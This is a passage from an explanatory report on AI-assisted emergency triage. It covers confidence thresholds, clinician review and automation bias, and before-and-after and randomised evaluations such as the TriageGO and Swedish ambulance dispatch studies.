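Researchers usually choose thresholds by convention or by performance on past data. Qiang and colleagues compared methods with the automated share fixed at 80% and 90%. Dvijotham and colleagues set the diagnostic model's cut-off midway between the value that matched the clinicians' sensitivity and the value that matched their specificity. In 2021, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* described COMPOSER, a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developers chose the cut-offs that gave the highest F2 score, which gives more weight to finding sepsis than to avoiding false alarms.

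None of these choices is based on the harm a wrong decision does to a patient at a particular hospital. These are research systems, though, and a product in use should meet a higher standard. A hospital should ask the vendor what the threshold is, which patients' data it came from, and what values of *H*, *R* and *h* would justify it. If the vendor can't give those values, the hospital can work backwards from the threshold. For example, if *h* is 0.05, a threshold of 0.80 implies that one wrong allocation is only about seven times as bad as one review.

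### What confidence can't catch

Any error that gets past the threshold is one the model was confident about. Qiang and colleagues' confidence score separated right predictions from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.8, so in about one in five pairs of a right and a wrong prediction, the wrong one had the higher confidence. *ELICITED* (2026) suggests a useful check on the worst of these errors. It counts every patient recorded at triage level 1 or 2 whom a model put at level 4 or 5, and measures how confident the model was. It also counts the cases that all the tested models undertriaged, which a second opinion from another of those models would not have caught.

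The simplest protection against a confident error is a red-flag rule, which sends a patient to a human however confident the model is. Oxygen saturation under 92% or new confusion could trigger one, since both are already warning signs in the ESI. The rules should only raise a patient's urgency, and there should be few of them. If 60 of the day's 300 patients have a pulse above 100, a rule for that alone would require more than the day's 40 reviews. The hospital can test each rule on past patients by counting how many critically ill people it would have flagged whom the model had confidently placed too low.

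Missing or wrong input needs its own check, because a model can assign high confidence to a prediction even when nobody has taken the patient's blood pressure. CRS-Triage lowers its confidence when fields are empty. When Qiang and colleagues deleted half of the recorded vital signs and other structured data, its reliability score for those data fell to about two-thirds of normal. They don't report how many patients the system then undertriaged. The score depends only on whether a field has a value, so a pulse of 118 mistyped as 18 counts as complete.

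CRS-Triage checks for wrong values by comparing what the vital signs suggest with what the written complaint suggests. Qiang and colleagues tested this by replacing patients' complaints with those of patients at other acuity levels. The comparison distinguished altered records from originals with AUCs of 0.82 and 0.80 on the two sets of records, so it is useful but would miss many errors. Simple rules can catch some of these, such as withholding a decision when blood pressure is missing or flagging a pulse of 18 in a patient who walked in.

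Patients unfamiliar to the model are harder to detect. A model trained on adults may give a confident answer for a child, because nothing in its calculation represents the difference. COMPOSER compares each new patient with past patients for whom it predicted well, and gives no prediction if the match is too poor. This check catches patients who look different from the training data, but may miss a change in what the data mean, such as when the laboratory starts using a new test.

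Doku found that kind of failure outside medicine, in a model that predicts film ratings. The model's confidence depended on how many past ratings it had. On later data, dropping the least confident 10% of predictions reduced the average error slightly, but dropping 25% made it worse than dropping none, because people's tastes had changed, making the old ratings misleading. Training five versions of the model and measuring how much they disagreed gave a better measure of confidence. A hospital could use the same method, although five models trained on the same outdated records can also agree on the wrong answer.

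These safeguards all use the same reviewers' time. If 15 of the day's 300 patients raise a red flag, ten lack a vital sign and five look unfamiliar, only ten of the 40 reviews remain for patients flagged for low confidence. Measuring the missing vital signs and rerunning the model before review could free up to ten more.

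## Designing the clinician's check

A rule for handing cases to a clinician depends on how often the clinician is wrong. Hospitals usually estimate this from clinicians working alone, but the error rate may differ when clinicians see the model's answer first. For example, in 100 cases, a clinician who decides independently and gets 5% wrong would leave five errors. If the model is right in 80 of those cases, a clinician who reviews its answers, corrects 40% of its 20 errors and wrongly changes 2% of its 80 correct answers would leave 13 or 14. The hospital therefore has to test how accurately clinicians review the model's answers, as well as how accurate the model is.

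### Where the clinician comes in

A clinician can approve every case, review only the cases the model defers, veto a decision within a time limit, or audit decisions afterwards. The times in this table assume 300 patients a day and two minutes per review.

| Arrangement | Errors it can catch | Staff time per day | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every case | Any, if the clinician really looks | 10 hours | The patient waits without a level |
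| Review deferred cases | Those where the model was unsure or a rule flagged the patient | 80 minutes for 40 cases | The hospital's chosen default applies |
| Veto within a time limit | Those someone notices in time | Anything up to 10 hours | The model's decision takes effect |
| Audit a sample afterwards | Repeated errors, usually too late for that patient | 30 minutes for 15 cases | Errors continue unnoticed |

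Nine emergency departments in Shanghai use the first arrangement. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* (Jiang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads the patient's vital signs and main complaint and recommends a triage level, which the triage nurse accepts or overrides. The ten hours in the table overstate the extra time needed here, because the nurse would have assessed the patient anyway. The nurse can also see the patient, so the check draws on information the model doesn't have. A doctor who rereads the same record in another room is less likely to notice an error.

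When clinicians review only the cases the model defers, they don't see its confident errors. Staff can catch some of these errors if they can also request a review, as nurses do on a telephone triage line in the US Midwest. Software with fixed rules recommends how soon the caller should get care, and the nurse can ask an emergency physician for a second opinion. Fogelson, Russi and colleagues (2026), in *A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety*, counted 15,196 of these consultations. The physicians made the advice less urgent in 34% of them and more urgent in 10%.

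Of the 5,164 callers whose advice became less urgent, about 130 (2.5%) were admitted to hospital, placed under observation or transferred within three days. This doesn't show that the other changes were safe, because Fogelson and colleagues didn't measure deaths or missed diagnoses, and some callers may have gone to hospitals outside the system. The physicians were also available only from 7 a.m. to 1 a.m., so the nurses had no second opinion for six hours a night.

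A veto is the riskiest of these arrangements in a busy department because silence counts as agreement. The log looks the same whether a nurse checked the breathless woman's level and agreed or was busy resuscitating someone else. The software should at least record whether anyone opened the case. If nobody opens it within, say, five minutes, the software could move the patient up a level or page a second nurse.

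An audit takes little clinician time but finds errors slowly. If the model is wrong in 5% of cases, a random sample of 15 cases a day contains less than one error on average. An audit is therefore better for finding patterns, such as undertriage of insulin users, than for protecting any particular patient.

### Whether clinicians catch wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when other evidence shows it is wrong. Most medical experiments on it have tested diagnosis, not triage.

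In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) randomised 457 US hospital clinicians to see a model's predictions with or without explanations. The clinicians judged written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, and were right 73.0% of the time without the model. An ordinary model without explanations raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

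Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a study of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group's diagnostic reasoning scores were 14 percentage points lower than the other group's after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, the drop in those cases was about 28 points. About 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

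Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

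A clinician who agrees with a wrong AI recommendation may have been misled by it, or may have made the same error alone because the case was hard. A test with no unassisted group would count all such errors as automation bias. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) compared physicians who could see the AI's suggestions with physicians who couldn't. When the AI was wrong, those who could see its suggestion made the same error in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%), compared with 19 of 47 (40.4%) for those who couldn't. The difference could be due to chance, and even if it is real, most of the shared errors would probably have happened without the AI.

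There seems to be no published experiment that gave triage nurses deliberately wrong urgency levels. *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)*, a 2026 study protocol, says that triage research has often overlooked clinicians' own biases and behaviour. The closest experiment is in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025), which tested whether nurses could recognise patients heading for an emergency. AONL's *Study offers insights on using AI in health care* reports that 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses took part in a remote-monitoring exercise. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%, but inaccurate ones made it much worse. The task resembles triage, but nearly all the participants were students, and they had no patient in front of them.

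The error rates in these experiments are also unrealistic. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on time-critical medical decisions, used a simulated system that gave wrong recommendations a quarter of the time, so that there would be enough errors to measure over-reliance but not so many that participants stopped trusting the system. In a hospital whose model is wrong 5% of the time, a nurse would see 19 correct recommendations for every wrong one. Nurses might well be less alert than the participants were, so the experiments may overstate how many errors nurses would catch.

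### Overriding correct advice

Clinicians can also ignore a model that is right. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2021) reports a randomised trial of 5,242 emergency calls, a task closer to triage than to diagnosis. A model analysed the calls and alerted the dispatcher if it detected a possible cardiac arrest. It recognised more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did alone, but its alerts did not significantly improve the dispatchers' recognition. The hospital equivalent would be a model that correctly puts the breathless woman at level 2 and a nurse who leaves her at level 3.

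Overriding can be worthwhile even when it adds errors. The best evidence from real triage comes from Dutch out-of-hours telephone lines, where rule-based software calculates an urgency and the nurse can change it. In *Accuracy of telephone triage in patients suspected of transient ischaemic attack*, Erkelens, Rutten and colleagues (2020) listened to the calls of 1,269 patients with possible stroke symptoms. The nurses overruled the software for 42.6% of these patients, raising the urgency twice as often as they lowered it.

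The share of patients with a stroke or another serious condition who were assigned an adequate urgency rose from 72% to 86%. Among the other patients, the share placed at low urgency fell from 48% to 40%. That means about 97 more serious cases were handled in time, and about 46 more patients got an unnecessary urgent response. The drop in low-urgency placements is probably real. Erkelens and colleagues argue that efficiency didn't suffer because the confidence intervals overlap, but both percentages come from the same patients, so overlap isn't a good test. The change still looks worthwhile, since a missed stroke does far more harm than an unnecessary home visit.

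The hospital's records might not show such overrides. In about a fifth of the calls, the nurse had clearly overruled the software but hadn't entered the new urgency, so the final urgency was unclear. For example, a nurse might promise an immediate ambulance while the system still showed a response within three hours. Anyone auditing the records would have scored the software's decision instead of the nurse's.

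Too many warnings can make staff ignore the correct ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* (Aqtam, Shouli and Alkorom, 2026) gives false-alarm rates of 72% to 99% for patient monitors. A triage model can easily reach that range. In the invented department of 1,000 patients, 207 of the 250 alerts at the 5% risk threshold, or 83%, would be false alarms. If nurses stop reading the alerts, the 5% threshold may find fewer ill patients than the 20% threshold. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework* (2026) cites evidence that accurate tools brought no benefit when they disrupted nurses' work or added to alert fatigue.

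### Counting errors removed and errors added

Suppose a model is wrong in 5% of 10,000 cases, and reviewers catch 40% of its errors and wrongly reverse 2% of its correct calls. The 40% figure is within the range for radiologists in the mammogram experiment.

$$\text{removed} = 500 \times 0.40 = 200, \qquad \text{added} = 9{,}500 \times 0.02 = 190$$

The review reduces the number of errors from 500 to 490. At two minutes a case, it takes 333 hours of staff time.

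In general, if *e* is the model's error rate, *s* the share of its errors that reviewers catch and *w* the share of its correct calls that they reverse, the review removes more errors than it adds only if

$$s\,e > w\,(1-e)$$

With *e* at 5% and *s* at 40%, the review stops helping once *w* passes about 2.1%. A more accurate model lowers this threshold. If a new version is wrong in only 3% of cases and the reviewers behave as before, they remove 120 errors and add 194, and the total rises from 300 to 374. A hospital should therefore measure the review's effect again when it updates the model.

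The count also leaves out how serious the errors are. Suppose, as before, that one undertriage is as bad as 20 overtriages or 100 reviews. After counting staff time, if the reviewers remove 200 undertriages and add 190 overtriages, the review does as much good as avoiding about 90 undertriages. If they remove 200 overtriages and add 190 undertriages, it does as much harm as 280 undertriages.

To find out whether the clinician is a safeguard, a hospital has to compare the AI plus a reviewer with the AI alone. Published studies rarely make this comparison. They usually compare clinicians with and without AI, which shows whether the AI helps the clinician. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials of doctors using LLMs, published from 2024 to 2026, and none showed that a doctor with the AI did better than the AI alone.

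One study reports enough detail to compare how many wrong answers physicians corrected after seeing AI advice with how many right answers they abandoned. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing the answer and sources from an LLM system called CORA. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

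The same counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. As reviewers, the physicians corrected 31 of its 92 errors (34%) but ended up wrong in 67 of the 644 decisions it had got right (10%). CORA helped the physicians, but their review added more errors than it removed. The physicians were answering multiple-choice questions, some of which CORA's underlying model may have seen in training, and they had no patient to examine, so a triage nurse at the bedside could do much better.

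To make this calculation for its own staff, a hospital needs to know, for each test case, the model's recommendation, the clinician's judgement without it, the final decision and the right answer. It should also record the time taken and whether anyone responded.

How often nurses agree with the model is a poor measure of how well they catch its errors. In the example of 10,000 cases, a perfect reviewer would agree with the model 95% of the time, while the reviewers who barely reduced its errors would agree 96% of the time. Agreement can still be informative alongside other results. In the study of TriageGO, an AI triage tool covered in the next section, it was linked to performance.

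### What the screen shows

Recording the nurse's judgement before showing the model's lets the hospital measure both the nurse's errors and the model's. If this takes too long for every patient, the hospital could do it for a random tenth. Recording the judgement first may not be enough to keep it independent. Physicians in a study by Chanda and colleagues answered first, and still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA disagreed and was wrong. The study had no group that saw CORA's answer first, so it can't show whether the order helped. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with an AI's opinion than with conventional resources, whether they got it first or second.

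Showing clinicians the reasons for a model's prediction has done little to protect them from its errors. Jabbour and colleagues showed half of their clinicians heatmaps marking the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. With the biased models, the heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points of accuracy lost, which could be chance. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that some of those heatmaps plainly highlighted bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. Explanations also add little when the model is right. In a test described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), AI predictions raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding explanations raised it only to 88.5%, and that difference could also be chance.

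Reasons can make a wrong answer more persuasive. When CORA was wrong and the physician's initial answer was right, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of CORA's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. Physicians were still sensible to consider the sources, because overall CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most raters found a supporting source and 65.8% of the time when they didn't.

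Showing the model's confidence probably carries the same risk. A calibrated figure helps the nurse identify cases that need a closer look, but it also discourages a closer look at confident errors, which deferral has already missed. If the model is overconfident, showing the figure is worse than showing no figure. A plain list of what the model used and what was missing, such as "no blood pressure recorded", might be safer because the nurse can check it against the patient, though nobody seems to have tested this in triage.

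Seeding means adding cases with known wrong recommendations to see whether reviewers catch them. It is the most direct way to measure *s*, but a hospital shouldn't give a real waiting patient a false triage level. The hospital can instead use old records in a practice session or mix them into an audit queue that no longer affects anyone's care. It must also add some cases with correct recommendations, or reviewers could score perfectly by rejecting everything.

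Measuring how often reviewers catch errors and how often they reverse correct recommendations takes more cases than a short training session provides. If reviewers catch 20 of 50 seeded errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 55%. If they reverse 20 of 1,000 correct recommendations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 3.1%, either above or below the 2.1% break-even point. Morey and colleagues recommend testing people and AI together, including when the AI performs badly. Morey says in Ohio State's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* that the team has to be able to cope with a poor algorithm.

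### What emergency nurses say

Nurses still want reasons for the system's recommendations. Jiang and colleagues surveyed 162 triage nurses who had used the Shanghai system for at least three months. Those who found its recommendations understandable viewed it more favourably. Their attitudes were linked about as strongly to whether they felt safe to question or override it without blame, and somewhat more strongly to how well it fitted their work. The survey measured attitudes at one point in time, so it can't show that better explanations would change how nurses use the system, or that nurses who like it use it well.

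Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 nurses at two Shanghai hospitals for *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*. Ten of the nurses had used such a system. Many of those interviewed expected it to save time and reduce differences between nurses. One said "we do not know what its judgment logic is", and another described so many pop-up windows that five or six patients were queueing by the time the form was complete. Nurses on a busy shift will probably click through a system like that as fast as they can.

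The nurses were also unsure who was in charge. "Should I take the lead or should AI take the lead?" one asked. Another asked who would be responsible if a nurse followed the system and a patient was treated too late. Mao and colleagues suggest that junior nurses may follow the AI because they lack experience, while senior nurses hesitate to overrule it because they fear a dispute afterwards. If so, unclear responsibility makes both groups less likely to correct the AI, and training alone won't fix that.

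A hospital can settle part of this in writing before launch, whatever the law requires. The policy should state who makes the final decision, when a nurse may override the system, and that the hospital won't punish a nurse who reasonably overrides or follows the system and turns out to be wrong. Otherwise the nurse is blamed for errors that the design made hard to catch. There is little evidence on how such policies work. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review published in November 2026, found no study that had evaluated accountability or redress after an AI-related error.

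### Keeping skills and loosening review

In the mammogram experiment, the most experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced, which suggests that the check depends on the clinician's skill. Nurses who rarely triage without a recommendation may lose the skill they need to notice a bad one, and new nurses may never develop it. Senior nurses interviewed in *Intention to Use Large Language Models Among Clinical Nurses in China* (2026) raised this concern, and one said, "What worries me most is that students stop thinking for themselves." The interviews are evidence that some nurses have this concern, but they did not measure whether skill was lost.

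For the random tenth of patients mentioned earlier, the hospital could hide the model's recommendation until the nurse has chosen a triage level. This would give nurses practice and let the hospital measure how well they triage unaided. A nurse who triages 30 patients a shift would make about 300 unaided decisions in 100 shifts. Each year, the hospital could compare a sample of these decisions with an expert panel's ratings. It could also have new nurses triage without the system until they reach an agreed standard.

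A hospital might reduce clinician review in stages, because full review is expensive and, as the model improves, may add more errors than it removes. For example, a clinician might approve every decision for the first 100 patients, review decisions after they take effect for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

Basing each stage on the number of critically ill patients seen would be safer. If 5% of patients become critically ill, the first 100 include about five, and a model that misses none of them could still plausibly have a true miss rate of around 50%. Seeing 60 critically ill patients would take about 1,200 visits, and if the model missed none of them, the highest plausible miss rate would fall to about 6%.

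The hospital can also loosen review for some decisions before others. Under the weights used above, wrongly raising a patient's urgency by a level counts as far less serious than wrongly lowering it, so the hospital could first let the model raise urgency without approval while a nurse still confirms every reduction. Next, it could stop reviewing every decision in the low-acuity queue and have a nurse check a random sample. The hospital should decide in advance which events would restore full review, such as a new model version or a single missed critical illness that a nurse would probably have caught.

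## What happened when emergency departments used AI triage

Few studies have examined AI triage in live use, and only such studies can show whether it makes patients better off. Tests on old records and in practice sessions with nurses are not enough. Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, searched for studies published up to February 2025. Of the 20 they could sort by type of evaluation, eight had tested a system live or on patients as they arrived. The review also covered diagnosis and patient flow, so the number for triage is probably smaller.

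Reviewers disagree on whether any randomised trials exist. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, published in June 2026, covered 14 studies and found no prospective or randomised trials. A 2025 review by Yi and colleagues counted five randomised trials, according to *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence–Based Nursing Interventions for Chronic Illness Care*, a review of reviews. Another 2025 review, *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, seems to cover mostly the same studies as Yi's, since the countries match except for Iran and the smallest study in each has 146 patients. It describes its studies as observational studies, cross-sectional evaluations and system development trials.

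A study can be called "prospective" without testing AI triage in use. In *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department*, Alomari, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) had physicians in Riyadh triage 138 patients and then had ChatGPT score the same patients. They collected the data as patients arrived but only compared the two sets of ratings, so the study can't show what would happen if ChatGPT's ratings determined the order in which patients were seen. A hospital that sees "prospective" in a vendor's brochure should check how the researchers assigned patients and whether the tool's output reached the nurse.

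### How TriageGO reaches a recommendation

TriageGO probably has the largest published study of live use. It began at Johns Hopkins University, and Radiometer, owned by the Danaher Corporation, now sells it. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

1. The nurse records what triage normally requires: age, sex, how the patient arrived, the main complaint, current medical problems, pulse, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, temperature and blood pressure.
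2. Models built for that particular department estimate three risks. One is critical care, meaning death in hospital or admission to intensive care. Another is emergency surgery within 12 hours of the decision about where the patient goes next. The last is admission to hospital.
3. Thresholds turn these risks into an acuity level. A high enough risk of critical care or emergency surgery gives level 1 or 2. For everyone else, the risk of admission decides between levels 3, 4 and 5.
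4. Within seconds, the nurse's screen shows the recommended level with reasons. The software calculates how much each piece of information raised or lowered the patient's risk and turns the result into sentences.
5. The nurse assigns a level, which may differ from the recommendation.

Suppose the department sets the level 2 threshold at an 8% risk of critical care. The breathless woman with diabetes has a 10% risk, so the tool recommends level 2 and might list her pulse of 108 among the reasons. The man with the twisted ankle has almost no risk of critical care or surgery and a 1% risk of admission, so the tool would probably recommend level 5.

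TriageGO's lower levels don't mean quite the same thing as those in the Emergency Severity Index. Under the index, a patient who needs blood tests and a scan belongs at level 3 even if she will almost certainly go home. TriageGO uses her risk of admission, so it may recommend level 4. A department that adopts the tool can therefore expect to place more patients in the low-acuity levels even if nobody's judgement of urgency changes.

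### Before and after in three departments

*Impact of artificial intelligence–based triage decision support on emergency department care* (Taylor, Chmura and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2025) is the main study. It compared the 180 days before three emergency departments in the Yale New Haven health system introduced the tool with the 180 days after, covering 174,648 visits. The table also includes figures from the economic study by Levin and colleagues for all patients at each triage level and for length of stay.

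| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Critical care patients placed at level 1 or 2 | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| Emergency surgery patients placed at level 1 or 2 | 41.2% | 39.2% |
| All patients at level 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| All patients at level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| All patients at level 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median time to the care area | 12 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Median stay in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

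The critical care result is the most important one for safety. Of every 1,000 patients who needed critical care, nurses placed 212 below level 2 before the change and 169 after it, a fall of about a fifth. The number of patients at level 1 or 2 barely changed, from 22,769 to 22,721, while total visits rose by almost 8,000, so the improvement didn't come from giving more people priority.

Triage did not improve for patients who needed emergency surgery, and nurses still placed about six in ten of them at level 3 or below. This is disappointing because surgery is one of the three outcomes the tool predicts. However, some of these patients may well have been stable on arrival, with appendicitis for example, and able to wait a while.

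The large increase at levels 4 and 5 probably explains much of the gain in speed, because many of these patients go to the fast track. It could also create a new danger if a seriously ill patient is placed among patients with minor injuries. The critical care figure is reassuring but doesn't rule this out, because it counts a critically ill patient at level 5 the same as one at level 3.

In a before-and-after comparison, the tool's estimated effect includes the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. The launches took place between May 2021 and April 2023. For a department that started in April or May, the 180 days before were mostly winter and the 180 days after were mostly summer, so respiratory infections and crowding would differ even without the tool. US emergency visits were also recovering from their fall early in the pandemic. Statistical adjustment accounts for some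 of these differences, and it reduced the tool's estimated effect on length of stay from 19 minutes to 15.6.

A comparison department would help more. If, for example, a similar hospital without the tool had improved from 79% to 81% on the critical care measure over the same months, the tool could account for only about half of the 4.3-point gain in the three departments.

The same weakness can make a tool look harmful. *Emergency AI Faces Workflow Barriers* describes a department where the share of stays over four hours rose from 19.8% to 26.1% after it introduced a model for predicting admissions. But few staff had used the model, and the mix of patients had changed. An adjusted analysis found no significant link between the model and length of stay.

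The study received funding from the tool's manufacturer. In disclosures that Levin and colleagues published in 2026, Danaher is listed as the funder of the economic study, and six of its eight authors report a financial link to a Danaher company. Levin and Jeremiah Hinson, a co-author of the 2025 study, work for Danaher Diagnostics and are entitled to royalties from the technology. Andrew Taylor, the first author in 2025, reports research funding from Beckman Coulter, another Danaher company. The figures come from routine hospital records, and these ties don't make them wrong. But the researchers chose the periods, outcomes and adjustments, so a replication by people without these ties would be very valuable.

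### Why agreeing with the tool may not help

Taylor and colleagues also found a link between nurses' agreement with TriageGO and better triage. This link would exist even if no nurse had ever seen a recommendation, so it is not evidence that nurses should agree with TriageGO more often.

Suppose a nurse and a tool each sort 1,000 patients into "priority" or "ordinary queue", and the nurse never sees the tool's answers. Each sorts 90% of the patients correctly, and their errors are unrelated. Both are correct for 810 patients and both are wrong for 10. They disagree on the other 180, and the nurse is correct for half of those. The nurse's accuracy is therefore 99% where the two agree and 50% where they disagree, even though the tool did not influence the nurse.

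Comparing nurses with each other has the same problem. A nurse who is right 90% of the time would agree with this hidden tool on 82% of patients, and one who is right 70% of the time on 66%, simply because the first nurse is more accurate. To find out whether following the advice helps, a hospital has to record the triage level the nurse assigns before she sees the recommendation, or show the recommendation for a random half of patients.

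### More visits and more revenue

Levin and colleagues used the same before-and-after data to estimate the tool's financial value to a hospital. Visits, excluding patients who left early, rose 9.6%, from 81,464 to 89,259, and revenue rose by $15.4 million. The effect on the hospital's margin depends on how one counts costs.

Levin and colleagues assume, as a hospital manager might, that 70% of costs are fixed, because the building and most of the staff cost the same however many patients come. On that assumption, the extra visits cost $2.9 million and the margin grows by $12.6 million. If every visit instead costs the same average amount, as public analyses usually assume, the margin grows by only $0.9 million. For a tool that makes a full department 5% more efficient, the break-even price is $66.02 per visit by the first method and $4.69 by the second. In a department with no extra patients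 waiting to come, the break-even price is at most $8.00, and only if managers cut overtime and contract staff. The starting margin of 5.8% is estimated from national data, not taken from these hospitals' accounts.

All of this assumes that the tool caused the extra visits, and the study's own figures suggest that it didn't cause all of them. Cutting the average stay of 311 minutes by 15.6 minutes would make room for about 5% more visits in the same total of patient-hours, and cutting it by the full 19 minutes would make room for only 6.5%. These figures are rough because they use medians, but they point to other causes, such as returning demand, for a good part of the 9.6% increase. Levin and colleagues acknowledge that any remaining bias in the 2025 study carries over into their estimates.

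A hospital can reasonably enter its own costs in the published spreadsheet. The $12.6 million figure is not evidence about safety, since a department can earn more by seeing patients faster even if it misses more illness.

### A randomised trial in Swedish ambulance dispatch

Random assignment keeps seasonal differences from biasing the comparison, because both groups are studied over the same months. The most careful randomised trial of AI prioritisation so far took place in ambulance dispatch, where someone must decide which patient gets the next free vehicle. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which ran at two Swedish centres between 2021 and 2024.

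The trial covered cases in which an ambulance became available while at least two adults with low-priority calls were waiting. The dispatcher selected these patients in the software, which marked the one with the highest predicted risk in a random half of cases and hid the result in the rest. After talking to the nurses who had taken the calls, the dispatcher sent the ambulance.

A decision counted as right if the ambulance went to the patient who turned out to have the highest National Early Warning Score, or tied for it. The score adds up points for abnormal vital signs. The ambulance crews who measured the vital signs didn't know which group the patient was in, and the models were trained on other outcomes, such as the need for treatment on the way. This test was stricter than the Yale study of TriageGO, where the main outcome was one the tool had been trained to predict.

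Across 1,245 such decisions, dispatchers were right 68.3% of the time with the tool and 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have been right 55.7% of the time. The tool nearly doubled the dispatchers' margin over chance and led to about one more right decision for every 17 uses. The median time from pressing the button to sending the ambulance also fell from 202 to 96 seconds, although the researchers hadn't planned that analysis.

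The evidence is weaker than those figures suggest. The odds ratio was 1.28, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.63, so the result only just reached significance. Spangler and colleagues simulated some missing vital signs, and they report that a different random seed can make the result non-significant. They had planned for 1,500 decisions but stopped early because the trial had to be included in a doctoral thesis. The groups were also uneven, with 660 decisions made with the tool and 585 without it, possibly because some dispatchers pressed the button again when no recommendation appeared. The patients in the two groups were similar, however.

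Dispatchers followed the tool in 80.9% of cases and overrode it about 126 times. Their overrides seem to have done more harm than good. If they had always followed the tool, they would have been right 72.2% of the time by the same measure, making about 26 more right decisions overall. Some of the overrides may still have been sensible, since the early warning score does not account for severe pain, for example.

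The software also showed the model's confidence, red for high and orange for low, in one of the few live tests of such a signal. The signal was informative, since the patient the model ranked first had the highest score in 78.5% of high-confidence cases and 67.4% of low-confidence ones. But dispatchers followed the two kinds of recommendation almost equally often, 81.7% and 80.3% of the time. In this trial, deferring to dispatchers in low-confidence cases and following the model in the rest would have been right 71.8% of the time, practically the same as always following the model.

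The model ranked patients only modestly well, scoring between 0.583 and 0.746 on the same scale as the AUC, depending on the outcome predicted. It still helped, probably because low-priority patients are so hard to tell apart over the telephone that even a modest model adds something. In the Danish cardiac arrest trial, by contrast, alerts from a model that outperformed dispatchers made no significant difference.

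### A good score that changed one treatment plan

The Dutch MARS-ED trial shows that an accurate prediction can make little difference. It tested RISKINDEX, a model that uses age, sex and routine blood results to predict death within 31 days. Because the model needs blood results, it is used after triage, when an internal medicine doctor is deciding what to do next. *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED) study protocol* (van Dam, van Doorn and colleagues, 2024) describes the plan for a pilot trial, and ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) summarises the results.

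A trial in Maastricht randomly assigned 1,303 patients to care with or without a risk score called RISKINDEX. The score predicted deaths with an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for doctors' answers to three questions about how worried they were. Yet it changed the treatment plan for only one of the 644 patients whose doctors saw it. Forty-five patients died in each group.

Doctors saw the score only after they had assessed the patient and made a preliminary plan. That order protects their independent judgement, but here it may also have made the score easy to ignore. The score was higher than the doctor expected for 26.6% of patients, or about 170 people, but the plan almost never changed even for them. One likely reason is that nobody had decided what a doctor should do about a high score. A high risk of dying within a month might call for intensive care, a longer stay or a conversation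 about the patient's wishes. TriageGO instead outputs a triage level, which already corresponds to a place in the queue.

With groups this size, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2.6 percentage points fewer deaths to 2.9 points more, so the equal number of deaths doesn't prove that the score was harmless. But the score changed only one plan, so it had little opportunity to do good or harm.

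### The reported fall in deaths in Istanbul

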